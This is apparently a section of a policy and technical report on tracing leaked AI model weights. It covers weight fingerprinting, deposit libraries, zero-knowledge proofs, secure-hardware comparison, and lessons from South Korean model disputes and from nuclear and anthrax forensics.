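A true match between two sets of weights shows that at least some of them come from the same starting weights, but not that they have the same developer. Researchers outside Meta made Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-2-7B, and the two models have an AWM similarity of 99.95%. Meta's earlier LLaMA-7B scores 0.81% against Llama-2-7B because Meta trained them separately.

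Even shared starting weights don't always mean that someone copied a trained model. Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related if both began from the same random initialization. Two developers could in principle produce such a pair by accident if they ran the same public code with its default seed. This is improbable for large models with different designs, but investigators should check for it before they accuse anyone of theft.

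A match doesn't show whether the library entry is the unknown file's parent, child or sibling, so the investigator needs dated records or other evidence of which model was derived from which. For a merged model, the match may identify only one of its parents.

The modelDNA tool can estimate how much each known parent contributed to a merge. It stores weights from fixed positions in every model. If y contains the stored weights of the merged model and xᵢ those of parent i, then

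y ≈ Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, with Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

The tool finds the shares αᵢ that fit best. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares. But adding a second parent slightly improves the fit even if that parent is unrelated to the model. Bin Adil and Aamir measure the improvement on a scale where an exact merge scores close to 1. A fine-tuned model that isn't a merge can score about 0.25, so the tool reports a merge only if the score is at least 0.30. If a true parent is missing from the library, the tool can only divide the shares among the parents it has.

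### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can copy much of the original's behaviour without copying its weights. If the new model starts from its own random weights, comparing its weights with the original's should find no match. Bin Adil and Aamir describe distillation as "invisible to weight forensics by construction".

If the student starts from an existing model, the comparison can find that model instead of the teacher. R1-Qwen-14B learned from a DeepSeek model's answers but started from Alibaba's weights, so its weights should match Alibaba's. Similar answers would suggest DeepSeek's involvement but wouldn't prove it. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts.

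Developers can prepare for distillation by marking their model's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes altering a model's output so that student models trained on it pick up a statistical pattern. The test for this pattern gives a p-value that limits the chance of wrongly concluding that a model was trained on the output. In experiments on school mathematics problems, the method detected student models more reliably than an older marking method when both left the original model about equally accurate.

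Despite its name, this is an embedded mark as defined here, so it can't help with answers collected before the developer introduced it.

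## What could developers deposit, and what would each deposit prove and reveal?

An investigator would learn the most from a model's weights, which are also what developers most want to keep secret. Developers could deposit something less sensitive, but investigators could then answer fewer questions about an unknown file. The table compares five possible deposits for a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, the size of Meta's Llama-2-70B.

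| Deposit | What it can prove | Changes it survives | What it exposes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the final file | An unknown file is an exact copy | None | Almost nothing | 32 bytes |
| Compact fingerprint | An unknown file is probably a descendant | Usually fine-tuning; otherwise depends on the method | Often the layer count, and some statistics of the weights | About 2 KB |
| Final weights | Descent, by any present or future method | Fine-tuning, quantisation, reordering and most pruning | The whole model | 140 GB |
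| Training checkpoints with logs | Descent from any stage of the run, and that the run began from random weights | The same as final weights | The model and how the developer trained it | 70 TB for 500 checkpoints |
| Initialisation record | Possibly, that a file came from this training run | Uncertain for large models | The architecture | A few KB for the seed and settings, or 140 GB for the starting weights |

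### Commitments

The simplest commitment a developer could deposit is a SHA-256 hash of the finished weights file. Nobody can recover the weights from this 32-byte hash, but it would identify a stolen copy only if the thief had not changed the file.

Developers could make hashes somewhat more useful by registering one for every copy they make, including quantised copies for testing (burner22 says the numbat file is one). They could also hash each large matrix separately. Seven such matrices in each of 80 layers would give 560 hashes, or about 18 KB. If someone fine-tuned only the attention matrices, the feed-forward hashes would still match, and even one matching matrix would be very strong evidence. A thief who knew about the scheme could still defeat it by changing one digit in every matrix.

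A developer can also mix a secret random number into the commitment. Nobody can then test a leaked file against the deposit without that number, so the developer controls whether a match is ever found. A plain hash is better for attribution because the investigator can check it without the developer's help. The random number is more useful for small records, such as a seed, which an outsider might otherwise guess and test.

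Commitments are also useful when the leaked file has been modified, because they bind the developer to the weights it held on a given date. If the developer later supplies a fingerprint, it can prove that the fingerprint comes from those weights, as explained below.

### Two kilobytes or 140 gigabytes

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the example model take

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

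The spectral trace, one of the compact fingerprints described earlier, has one number for each of seven kinds of matrix in each layer:

7 × 80 = 560 numbers

At four bytes per value, the fingerprint takes up about 2 KB, and the weights take up roughly 60 million times as much space. The reason to prefer a fingerprint is to keep the weights secret rather than to save space, since all 140 GB would fit on a cheap portable drive.

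Even the 2 KB record gives something away. Anyone who knows the method can divide 560 by seven and learn that the model has 80 layers. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a record whose length doesn't depend on the number of layers. It uses only the gate matrix in each layer's feed-forward block. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the matrix's singular values, rescaled to add up to 1, the layer's number is

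f = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The value f is roughly the number of directions in which the matrix has a substantial effect. Four equal singular values give f = 4, and one dominant value gives f close to 1. The method then averages f over neighbouring layers so that every model has the same number of values. The result may still reveal something about the model's width, because f can't exceed the number of singular values.

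Other fingerprints disclose the architecture openly. The refusal-based fingerprint in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* comes with a record of the model's width, layer count and time of measurement. These details help others repeat the measurement, but a company that keeps its architecture secret may object to sharing them.

Shrinking a fingerprint can also weaken it. When the same study compressed its fingerprint into a short string of bits, the similarity between a merged descendant of Llama-3.1-8B and its parent fell from 0.78 to 0.50. The compressed version still identified the right family for all 76 test models, but with a smaller margin for error.

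A smaller record isn't always worse, though. Wang and colleagues tested a reduced version of GhostSpec that keeps two numbers per layer, or 160 for the example model. Among the pairs they list individually, descendants scored at least 0.70 and unrelated models at most 0.43. OPT-6.7B, which the full version wrongly placed just above its threshold, scored 0.34 against Llama-2-7B. But the list has just four unrelated pairs, so this version would need far more testing before a library relied on it.

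### Why stored weights last longer

A fingerprint also ties the library to the method in use on the day of the deposit. A library that had collected parameter-distribution fingerprints in the summer of 2025 would now have 320 numbers for each 80-layer model. Later tests have shown that independent models often score highly on that method, but the library couldn't compute AWM scores instead, because AWM needs the weight matrices. If it had stored the weights, it could measure them again with AWM.

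A partial deposit would keep some of this flexibility, though future methods might need matrices it leaves out. AWM uses only the embeddings and the query and key matrices, which make up about 9% (13 GB) of Llama-2-70B's weights. Nobody could run the model from that part alone, so a theft from the library would do much less damage.

Alternatively, the developer could keep the weights, deposit a commitment and a fingerprint, and promise to compute new fingerprints when better methods appear. The developer gives up almost no secrecy this way. The arrangement fails if the developer deletes the weights, goes out of business or refuses to cooperate after a leak, so the agreement should at least require the developer to retain the weights.

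Whether a fingerprint survives also depends on how a thief modifies the model. A thief would probably start by removing the model's refusals. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, two models modified this way still had a similarity of about 0.5 to the original, compared with less than 0.1 for unrelated models. That is high enough for a match, but much lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

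Training a model to lose its fingerprint can ruin it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B while pushing the direction of its weights away from the original. When the cosine similarity between the new and original weights had fallen to 97%, the model's average score on eight standard tests had dropped from 63 to 40. At 87% similarity, the score was 33, close to guessing. This suggests that crude attempts to remove a fingerprint would damage the model, but a thief could use a gentler method or more computing power.

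### Checkpoints and starting weights

A library that accepts only finished models would have nothing from a run that leaked before it ended. According to its page, the numbat file comes from about 93% of the way through training. If so, the final weights would probably match it well, but they might not have existed when the file appeared. To cover such a leak, developers would have to make deposits during training.

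Early checkpoints need closer spacing than late ones. In a small experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained a model with 350 million parameters for 360,000 steps and compared the weights at intervals of 50,000 steps. The cosine similarity was 56% between steps 10,000 and 60,000, but 94% between steps 310,000 and 360,000. Nobody has published the same measurements for a frontier model, so the right spacing for one is unknown.

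A full series of checkpoints takes much more space. OLMo, a fully public language model, has over 500 published checkpoints with training logs, according to Inha University (2026). For the 70-billion-parameter example, 500 checkpoints of 140 GB each would take 70 TB. Resuming training exactly from a checkpoint also requires the training algorithm's records. Adam, a common algorithm, keeps two running averages per weight, which would add 560 GB to every checkpoint at four bytes per average. A numbat checkpoint would take 28 TB for the weights alone, if the model is as large as claimed.

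The logs may be more sensitive than the later checkpoints. They can show the learning rate, the mixture of training data, the hardware and the failed attempts, all of which would help a competitor train its own model. Weights alone don't show how someone produced them, but a series of checkpoints with logs can show a model developing from random numbers, which is evidence that the developer didn't start from someone else's model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, which is meant to provide such evidence without handing over the records.

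The initialisation record could be the random starting weights, or the seed with the code, software versions and settings that generate them. A developer could deposit it before training starts. The starting weights would be nearly useless to a thief because they contain nothing the model has learned, but they would disclose the dimensions of every matrix.

There is good evidence that the random start affects the trained weights. Zeng and colleagues trained four 350-million-parameter models on the same data in the same order with different seeds, and the models' invariant terms had similarities of only about 2%. This shows that different starts lead to different weights, but not that an investigator can match a finished model to its start. SeedPrints claims that such matching is possible, but its main evidence comes from small models. Until someone repeats the test at frontier scale, an initialisation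 record can easily supplement other deposits but not replace them.

### Solar Open 100B

A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 shows what training records can add to a comparison of public weights. The government was funding five teams to build foundation models, the large general models that other products are based on, and planned to eliminate one team that month. Upstage had entered Solar Open 100B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model.

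On 1 January, Seok-hyun Ko, the chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed on GitHub that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Digital Today, a South Korean news outlet, Ko based the claim on the cosine similarity of the two models' LayerNorm weights. LayerNorm rescales the numbers passing through a transformer, using one learned weight for each coordinate. Developers usually set all of these weights to 1 before training.

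If the weights stay positive and fairly close to 1, any two models will have a high cosine similarity. Take two lists whose ups and downs have nothing to do with each other:

a = (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and b = (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8)

Their cosine similarity is

a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖) = 4.00 / 4.16 ≈ 0.96

But subtracting the average, 1, leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2), which have a correlation of zero. The high score came entirely from the shared average. Most other weights in a transformer average about zero, so their cosine similarities don't have this problem.

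Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, responded on 2 January by presenting training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government at the company's office and about 2,000 more online. He said that high LayerNorm similarity was normal between independent models.

Kim also argued that the LayerNorm weights were only about 0.0004% of the model. The figure is right. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives the model 102.6 billion parameters, 48 layers and a width of 4,096. With two LayerNorm steps per layer, the share is

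2 × 48 × 4,096 / 102.6 billion ≈ 0.0004%

However, this doesn't support his further claim that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. It shows only that the analysis behind the accusation left out the rest. Examining a small share isn't a flaw in itself, since that share still contains 393,216 numbers. If those numbers had agreed closely after the averages were subtracted, the evidence for a connection would have been strong.

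Kim's other arguments concerned the design. Solar Open's vocabulary has about 196,000 tokens and GLM's has about 150,000. They share about 80,000, or 41% of Solar Open's. Kim said that related vocabularies usually overlap by more than 70%. This makes simple copying of the vocabulary unlikely, but someone can replace a vocabulary and keep most of a model's weights. According to the technical report, some of the resemblance in architecture is deliberate. Upstage stayed close to the expert settings of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with eight of 128 experts chosen for each token and one more that is always active.

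Ko later apologised publicly. In *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, Lee (2026) quotes him accepting that LayerNorm similarity alone couldn't support his conclusion and that he had raised the suspicion without verifying it.

Anyone could test Ko's claim without Upstage's private records, because Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air are both open-weight and their attention matrices can be compared with a properly calibrated method. But that comparison could rule out descent only from GLM-4.5-Air, or from whichever other models the library contained. Upstage made the broader claim that it had trained Solar Open from scratch, without deriving it from any other model, open or closed. The logs and checkpoints were evidence for that claim.

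The later government evaluation was a better check than the one-day briefing, where the company chose what to present. Ten outside experts reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Upstage advanced to the next round, and the vice minister in charge said the evaluators had raised no problem with its weights, as Digital Today reported.

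### Naver Cloud

The same evaluation eliminated Naver Cloud, the cloud computing arm of South Korea's largest search company. Its HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B model used a vision encoder to turn images into numbers that the language model could process. Naver had taken the encoder's weights from Alibaba's Qwen and fine-tuned them.

Lee reports that outside developers found a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a correlation of at least 98.98% between the two encoders. The correlation matters because it removes the effect of a shared average, which had produced the misleading score for Solar Open. Naver also admitted using the encoder. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) points out that Naver had mentioned the encoder in its technical report.

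The dispute was therefore about whether the project's rules allowed Naver to reuse the encoder. Naver said that it had developed the system's core language model entirely by itself, and that reusing a standard encoder was normal engineering. The ministry agreed that Naver had broken no licence. But the project required teams to start from newly initialised weights, and on 15 January the ministry ruled that Naver had not met this requirement. Naver accepted the decision. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that a better test for the project would be whether a team has the rights and control to modify and run its model independently.

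In this case a public sample was enough, because Alibaba had released the encoder and outsiders could find the match without Naver's help. If the encoder had come from a closed model, outsiders would have had nothing to compare it with, and the evaluators would have had to rely on Naver's technical report and training records.

The case also shows that a deposit should cover each separately trained part of a model. A fingerprint of HyperCLOVA's language model alone would have missed the Qwen encoder, and a library that matched only the encoder might have attributed the whole system to Alibaba.

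### Proving that a fingerprint is honest

A developer that deposits only a fingerprint could measure a different model or invent the numbers. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. Here, it can prove that the fingerprint was correctly computed from the committed weights, which rules out invented numbers and the use of any model other than the committed one.

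HuRef's version starts with a table X̂ that contains the embeddings of 4,096 rare tokens. Zeng and colleagues choose rare ones because later training probably changes them least. The developer picks a random number t and publishes the commitment

cm = commit(model, X̂, t)

It then computes three invariant terms for each of the model's last two layers. Two come from the attention products described earlier, and the third comes from the feed-forward matrices W₁ and W₂:

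M_f = X̂W₁W₂X̂ᵀ

The two layers produce six tables with about 100 million numbers in total. Publishing them could disclose the model's size and the distribution of its weights, so a public encoder condenses them to 512 numbers. An image generator then turns those numbers into a picture of a dog, and related models produce similar pictures. In a test, 72 people chose from 18 pictures and matched a descendant's picture to its base model's 95% of the time.

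Finally, the developer generates a proof that it knows a model, a table X̂ and a number t that match the commitment and produce the published picture through the steps above. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the developer swaps in another model after making the commitment, the proof fails.

For attribution, a numerical score would be more useful than an image of a dog. HuRef describes another proof for this, in which the developer of a closed model computes the cosine similarity between its model's invariant terms and those of an open-weight model. In principle, the same procedure could work for a leaked file. The investigator would give the developer the file's invariant terms and receive a score with a proof that it is correct.

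Computing the fingerprint's invariant terms takes little processor time, and training the encoder took two hours on one consumer graphics card. Zeng and colleagues tested the method on models as large as Falcon-180B, which is two and a half times the size of Qwen2.5-72B. It matched all 51 descendants in the test to the right base model. Similarity between 28 independently trained models averaged 0.38%, although OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, two sizes in one Meta series, scored 46%.

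The amount of computing needed for the proof is much less certain, because the HuRef paper reports no proving times. By a rough count, the calculation for a model like LLaMA-7B involves about 2 trillion multiplications, roughly as many as the model performs to process 300 tokens of text. Proving a calculation usually takes far more computing than doing it, but this calculation is fairly small. It grows with the model's width but not its depth, because HuRef measures only two layers.

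A proof for the refusal-based fingerprint would take more computation, because it would have to cover running the model on about 500 prompts. At 20 tokens each, that is 10,000 tokens, or over 30 times as much calculation as HuRef for a model of the same size. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* proposes such a proof only as a theoretical design.

Checking only a sample of the calculation could reduce the computation needed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which a company runs its model and commits to every intermediate result. The checker then picks a random path from an output back to the input and tests whether each result along it agrees with the committed weights. The protocol treats the network's architecture as public, so it would not suit a developer that wants to hide it.

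### Comparing two models in secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof works best when one side's model is public or the investigator is willing to share measurements of it. A government may not want to show a leaked file to the company it suspects, especially if the file came from an intelligence source. Secure hardware could compare the two models without either side seeing the other's.

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read it. It can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running, called an attestation. Some recent data-centre graphics chips have such a mode. A comparison could work as follows:

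1. The company and the government agree on a comparison program, such as AWM, and both inspect its code.
2. The hardware loads the program and sends both sides an attestation, which they check against the code they approved.
3. Each side encrypts its weights with a key that only the program can use, and sends them in.
4. The program hashes the company's weights and checks that they match the commitment in the library.
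5. It compares the two models, releases the result and deletes everything else.

The comparison should take little computing. AWM takes under 30 seconds on an ordinary graphics card for the models in its published tests. The time for its matching step grows roughly with the cube of the model's width, so a model twice as wide might take eight times as long, which is still only minutes. Most of the effort would go into agreeing on the program and protecting the machine. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a comparison between language models of any size.

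The program should release as little as possible. If it gave an exact score for any file, an investigator could submit a series of altered files and use the changes in the score to learn about the company's weights. The two sides could prevent most of this by limiting the number of comparisons and releasing only "match", "no match" or "inconclusive".

They would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers with physical access to this kind of hardware have repeatedly extracted secrets from it, so neither a company nor a government should send valuable weights to a machine that the other side controls. The two sides could instead put the machine in a room that both guard, disconnect it from all networks and destroy its storage afterwards.

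A trial with two open-weight models would be an easy first step, because anyone could check the result by repeating the comparison on an ordinary computer. The trial would test the hardware and the program, but not whether a company had committed to its real model, which is a problem for whoever holds the library.

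## Who could hold the library, and how would they know that deposits are genuine?

A library that held the weights of every frontier model would be a very attractive target for thieves. Storing only fingerprints would make it much less attractive, but the holder would have to rely more on developers' word that their deposits are genuine. The choice of holder therefore depends on what developers deposit and on who has to believe the library's attributions.

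### Five possible holders

No such library appears to exist yet for closed models, so the ratings below are judgements rather than results.

| Holder | Security against theft | Independence | Technical skill | Acceptance by rival states | Speed in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a duty to preserve | Best, since there is no extra copy | Poor | High | Poor | Hours, if it cooperates |
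| Private escrow agent | Moderate | Moderate, since the developer usually pays | Low at first | Poor | Days, if anyone disputes the release |
| National AI institute or regulator | Moderate to good | Good towards companies, poor towards its own government | Good in a few countries | Poor | Hours at home |
| International body | Poor with weights, good with hashes | Best | Needs building up | Uncertain | Days or weeks |
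| Linked national libraries | Moderate, but one theft exposes one country | Poor when a country must answer about its own models | Uneven | Best | Hours at home, longer abroad |

A law could require each developer to keep its weights and compare them with an unknown file on request. The developer knows its model best, but it would be investigating its own leak. Even if someone else held a cryptographic commitment to the weights, the developer could still delete them.

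Escrow agents already hold software source code for customers in case the supplier goes bankrupt. An agent could hold encrypted weights in the same way without being able to read them. The developer would split the key among several parties by a method called secret sharing. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and gives out points on the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x

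The agent gets f(1) = 10, a regulator gets f(2) = 13 and the developer keeps f(3) = 16. Any two of them can work out the line and find the key at x = 0, but one alone cannot, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real schemes use huge numbers and remainder arithmetic so that one share reveals nothing about the key. The agent and the regulator could open the deposit together if the developer collapsed or refused to help, but neither could open it alone.

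A national institute or regulator would have legal powers that an escrow agent lacks. Some governments also have specialists who test frontier models, for example at the UK's AI Security Institute. But a government might not want to admit that its leading company had lost its weights, and developers might fear that its intelligence agencies would use the deposits. American and Chinese companies would be very unlikely to deposit weights with each other's governments.

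An international body would be more neutral, but a single break-in could expose every developer's weights. The body could avoid most of this risk by holding only commitments and their dates.

With linked national libraries, each country keeps records of its own developers' models and answers questions from other countries. No government has to give secrets to a rival, but a government can lie when asked about one of its own companies.

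The most promising arrangement combines several of these. Developers would keep the full weights, national institutes would hold fingerprints and perhaps some of the weight matrices, and an international body would hold only commitments, dates and a directory of whom to ask. For nuclear material, countries have already chosen to keep libraries at the national level.

### How countries identify stray nuclear material

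When police seize uranium or other radioactive material with no trustworthy label, investigators measure it and compare the results with data on material of known origin. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, published *Development of a National Nuclear Forensics Library* (2018), voluntary guidance on keeping such data ready. Such a library includes experts as well as data, because somebody has to interpret the measurements.

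For each batch of material, a country can record who made it, who holds it, when it was processed and who shipped or received it. The technical records cover isotope ratios, chemical impurities and physical form, with the uncertainty of each measurement. The guidance also rates how well each property distinguishes one source from another, and for uranium ore it rates trace elements high and uranium concentration low. A country with few radioactive materials may need only a list of serial numbers and labels.

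The central question is whether seized material is consistent with the country's holdings. Experts can compare it directly with a stored sample, with a calculation of what a certain reactor would produce, or with measurements from many known sources. The IAEA describes four possible outcomes:

- All the measured properties agree within their uncertainty, so the material is consistent with a known material.
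- Some agree, so the two may be related.
- None agree, so a relationship is unlikely.
- The measurements are inconclusive.

The guidance gives the example of a country whose only uranium plant opened ten years ago. If radioactive decay shows that the seized uranium is 30 years old, that plant did not make it. Ruling out a source this way is often easier than finding the right one. Even a full match doesn't necessarily show where the uranium came from, because material from elsewhere may have the same properties.

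Canada made its nuclear regulator, which already kept track of the country's nuclear materials, responsible for its national nuclear forensics library. *Overview of Canada's National Nuclear Forensics Library Development Programme* (El-Jaby, Hinton and colleagues) describes a prototype for uranium ore concentrate. Its designers kept the database separate from the analysis software, with only a read-only link between them, so that no analysis could alter the records. Only specific staff would have access. The main test of the prototype was whether it could be used to determine, with a stated level of confidence, if unlabelled samples were consistent with the known Canadian material.

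An AI library could copy all of this, including the test with unlabelled samples, but it should make that test harder by adding samples from models outside the library. An early Canadian trial of the pattern-matching method used one blind sample from each of nine sources in six countries. The method separated the sources well, but every sample came from a source in the collection, as in some evaluations of model fingerprints.

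### Why the nuclear data stay national

May, Davis and Jeanloz (2006), in *Preparing for the Worst*, proposed an international data bank to identify the source of the material in a terrorist's nuclear bomb. It would contain measurements, physical samples of about a gram or less, and agreed procedures for handling both. Laboratories in several countries would make the measurements under a body such as the IAEA, to avoid suspicion of political bias.

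May and colleagues expected objections about military and commercial secrets. They suggested keeping part of the database classified and letting approved analysts from the participating countries query it in an emergency. The queries could use hashes of the measurements to limit how much sensitive data was exchanged. If a country refused to hand over a sample, inspectors could demand access to one after an attack. Countries would have reason to take part because they would get a say in deciding who was responsible, and because refusing to supply samples would attract suspicion.

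Hashing works only if both sides store exactly the same values. Laboratories can round their measurements in an agreed way to help them match, but slightly different measurements can still round to different values.

Britain's Royal Society also called for shared international databases, according to World Nuclear News' *Report calls for global sharing of data on radioactive materials* (2008). But a shared library requires countries to exchange information that many consider secret. *International Nuclear Forensics Cooperation* (Dreicer, Hutcheon and colleagues, 2009) called this the biggest challenge. In *National Nuclear Forensics Libraries* (2010), LaMont, Wacker and colleagues described an international library as "generally not acceptable to most countries". They expected countries to agree on so few shared measurements that the library would be of little use to investigators. Model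 fingerprints involve a similar trade-off between secrecy and usefulness.

LaMont and colleagues preferred national libraries, which let each country keep its own data. Dreicer and colleagues reported that work had begun on a directory of libraries that could answer queries without releasing restricted data. Under later IAEA guidance, one country can ask another whether seized material is consistent with that country's holdings, or ask to use samples located there for comparison. Countries decide what to share and have no duty to disclose sensitive information.

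### Where weights differ from uranium

A nuclear library can store a sample far too small to make a bomb, but a complete copy of a model's weights is as useful to a thief as the original. An archive of full weights is therefore much more dangerous than an archive of nuclear samples. The closest equivalent of a small nuclear sample is a partial deposit of the weights, such as the matrices that AWM needs.

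Copying also makes theft harder to notice. A careful stocktake should show that uranium is missing, but a thief can copy weights perfectly and leave the original untouched, so a developer may have lost control of its model even if it still has every file.

The weights are also much easier to change than the mix of isotopes in uranium. Changing that mix takes industrial equipment, but anyone with a copy of a model can reorder its units with almost no effort.

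"Consistent with the country's holdings" would also mean less for AI, because thousands of people in many countries may have copies of the same open-weight model. If an unknown file matches Qwen, almost any country could truthfully say that the file is consistent with something it holds. It would be more useful to ask whether the file is related to an unpublished model that somebody in the country trained.

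An advantage of weights is that measuring them doesn't use them up. Laboratories can run the same comparison program on exact copies of the same files and should get the same result, apart from rounding. But weights don't decay, so investigators can't determine their age as they can with uranium and need a dated record from another source.

### False deposits

Suppose a company sells one model but deposits the fingerprint of another, with a valid zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the fingerprint belongs to the committed weights, but not that customers use those weights. If the model that the company sells leaks, a search of the library may find no match, and investigators may wrongly rule the company out.

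The easiest check is to compare each new deposit with the models already in the library. If a supposedly new frontier model turns out to be a fine-tuned copy of Llama, the developer would need to explain why. If the holder has the full weights, it can also run the model and compare the test scores with those the developer published. A small decoy would usually fail this second check, but a capable model from an abandoned training run might pass.

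May and colleagues thought later analyses could expose fake nuclear samples. A decoy model is harder to expose by examining the deposit alone, because it may be a genuine model that the company doesn't use, so the holder has to link the deposit to the model in use.

One way to check that deposits are genuine is to sample servers without notice. Inspectors pick a server at random, record the hash of the weights loaded on it and look for that hash among the developer's commitments. Developers often store weights in several formats and split them across machines, so the commitments should cover every version and part in use. The developer must not learn which server the inspectors have chosen until they are watching it, or it could load the deposited model first.

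If a share q of the servers runs an undeclared model and inspectors check n servers at random, the chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 5%, 60 checks give a 95% chance of finding it. With q = 0.1%, 60 checks give only about a 6% chance, and reaching 95% would take roughly 3,000. Inspectors could improve their chances by concentrating on the machines best suited to running large models, but the checks wouldn't cover a data centre that the inspectors don't know about.

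If a model is on sale, the holder can also send it prompts through ordinary customer accounts, run the same prompts on the deposited weights, and compare the outputs. The company must not be able to recognise these accounts, because it could then send their requests to the deposited model instead of the one it sells to other customers.

Text alone is weak evidence that a deposit is genuine, because the company could train a decoy on its real model's answers. The token-ranking signatures of Finlayson and colleagues are much harder for outsiders to forge, but they depend only on the final layer, which the company has and could attach to a decoy. A better test compares next-token probabilities on many secret prompts, because these probabilities depend on the whole model. Rounding normally causes small differences, so the holder would first have to measure how much the probabilities vary between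 honest runs.

Many interfaces don't return these probabilities. The company could instead store them for each answer and immediately publish a hash of the record combined with a secret random number. The holder would later reveal which requests were its own and ask the company to open those records. The company would not have known which answers the holder would check. If the company kept its weights rather than depositing them, it could use a protocol like those described in the previous section to prove that those answers came from the committed model.

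Attested hardware could make the check continuous. The processor would sign a statement containing the hash of the loaded weights, and the library's holder would compare that hash with the deposit's. The statement must cover the weights as well as the program, because an approved program can run an undeclared model. The holder should also send a new random number for the processor to include in each statement, so that the company can't replay an old one.

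Output comparisons catch a company that sells a different model from the one it deposited, and server checks also cover internal use. None of these checks would detect a model on hidden machines that aren't connected to any public service.

### Samples from possible suspects

The FBI faced a similar problem after someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores in the United States in 2001. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The letters contained the Ames strain, which had become common in laboratories, so some of the laboratories with comparison samples were also possible sources of the attack.

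The FBI collected Ames samples from laboratories around the world and compared them with the spores from the letters. It connected the letters to a flask called RMR-1029 at a US Army research institute, as the review committee's chair explained in *Opening Statement by Alice P. Gast*. The FBI's main suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an army researcher with access to the flask. He maintained his innocence until his death in 2008.

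The National Research Council reports that the FBI worked out whom to ask for samples from a list of laboratories registered to work with anthrax, inventory records, and records of every transfer between 1997 and 2001. Investigators identified 16 American laboratories as possible holders of the Ames strain, and the Justice Department later put the confirmed number at 15. No comparable public record exists of who has copies of closed models' weights. A register of large training runs would show an AI library whose deposits were missing.

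The National Academies announced the committee's main conclusion in the title of *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). According to the announcement, problems with the sample collection limited how strong a conclusion it could support. *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11* (Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan, 2011) reports that the committee also found that the FBI had overstated the scientific link between the flask and the letters.

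The flask was not the immediate source of the spores, because someone would have had to grow more from its contents. The Washington Times (2011) reports that the committee said the FBI had not fully explored other explanations for the similarities. Even an excellent comparison would not have identified the person responsible, and the same is true of a match to a base model.

If possible suspects choose their own samples, one dishonest suspect can make the collection unreliable. For AI models, inspectors should choose the file themselves or watch the developer copy it from a running system. They should also keep enough of the original to test again, because a better fingerprinting method could strengthen or weaken the attribution of a disputed model. David Relman, the committee's vice chair, said that newer DNA sequencing could have done this for the link to the flask.

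### Claiming somebody else's model

A dishonest developer can also deposit a fingerprint that matches other people's models. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a false claim attack. It works against fingerprints that compare how two models respond to a set of test inputs. The attacker makes these inputs so easy that most competent models respond alike, and then presents the similarity as evidence of copying.

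For a picture x, the attacker can use

x̄ = x − γ · sign(∇J)

Here J is the error of the attacker's model on the picture, ∇J shows how the error changes with each pixel, and γ is the size of the adjustment. Moving against the gradient makes the picture easier to classify. In a test of one fingerprinting method with pictures of dogs, the attack reduced the average distance between independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. Modified copies of the original model had an average distance of 0.108, so the attack made independent models look more closely related than real copies.

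FIT-Print makes the developer choose a target first. The target can be a logo drawn as a 16 × 16 grid of black and white squares, which gives 256 bits. The developer adjusts the test pictures until the model's outputs spell out this pattern. To test a suspect model, a verifier calculates the share of wrong bits:

bit error rate = number of wrong bits / 256

A model that produced random bits would get about half of them wrong. FIT-Print accepts a match if the error rate is below 0.316, which allows at most 80 wrong bits. If each bit were an independent coin toss, the probability of passing would be

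Σ (from d = 0 to 80) C(256, d) / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁹

where C(256, d) is the number of ways to choose which d bits are wrong. Making many unrelated models produce the same arbitrary logo should be much harder than making them all recognise a dog.

In the main experiments, FIT-Print identified all 48 copied or modified models and made no false match in 144 comparisons with independent models. Shao and colleagues also tried and failed to defeat it by including independent models when they optimised the test pictures. If the 144 comparisons had been statistically independent, zero errors would put the false-match rate below about 2%, but they reused the same models. Most experiments used small image classifiers, and the tests on language models covered only GPT-2 and BERT. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that FIT-Print resists false claims.

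An investigator who can compare weights directly has less need for this defence. But someone could make a simpler false claim by depositing a copy of another developer's model in a library of weights under their own name. A dated register would help with both problems. In the FIT-Print scheme, the developer gives a trusted third party the model, the test inputs and the target pattern. If two developers claim the same model, the later registration loses. No such registrar exists yet, and Shao and colleagues suggest that an intellectual property office or an AI regulator could do this job.

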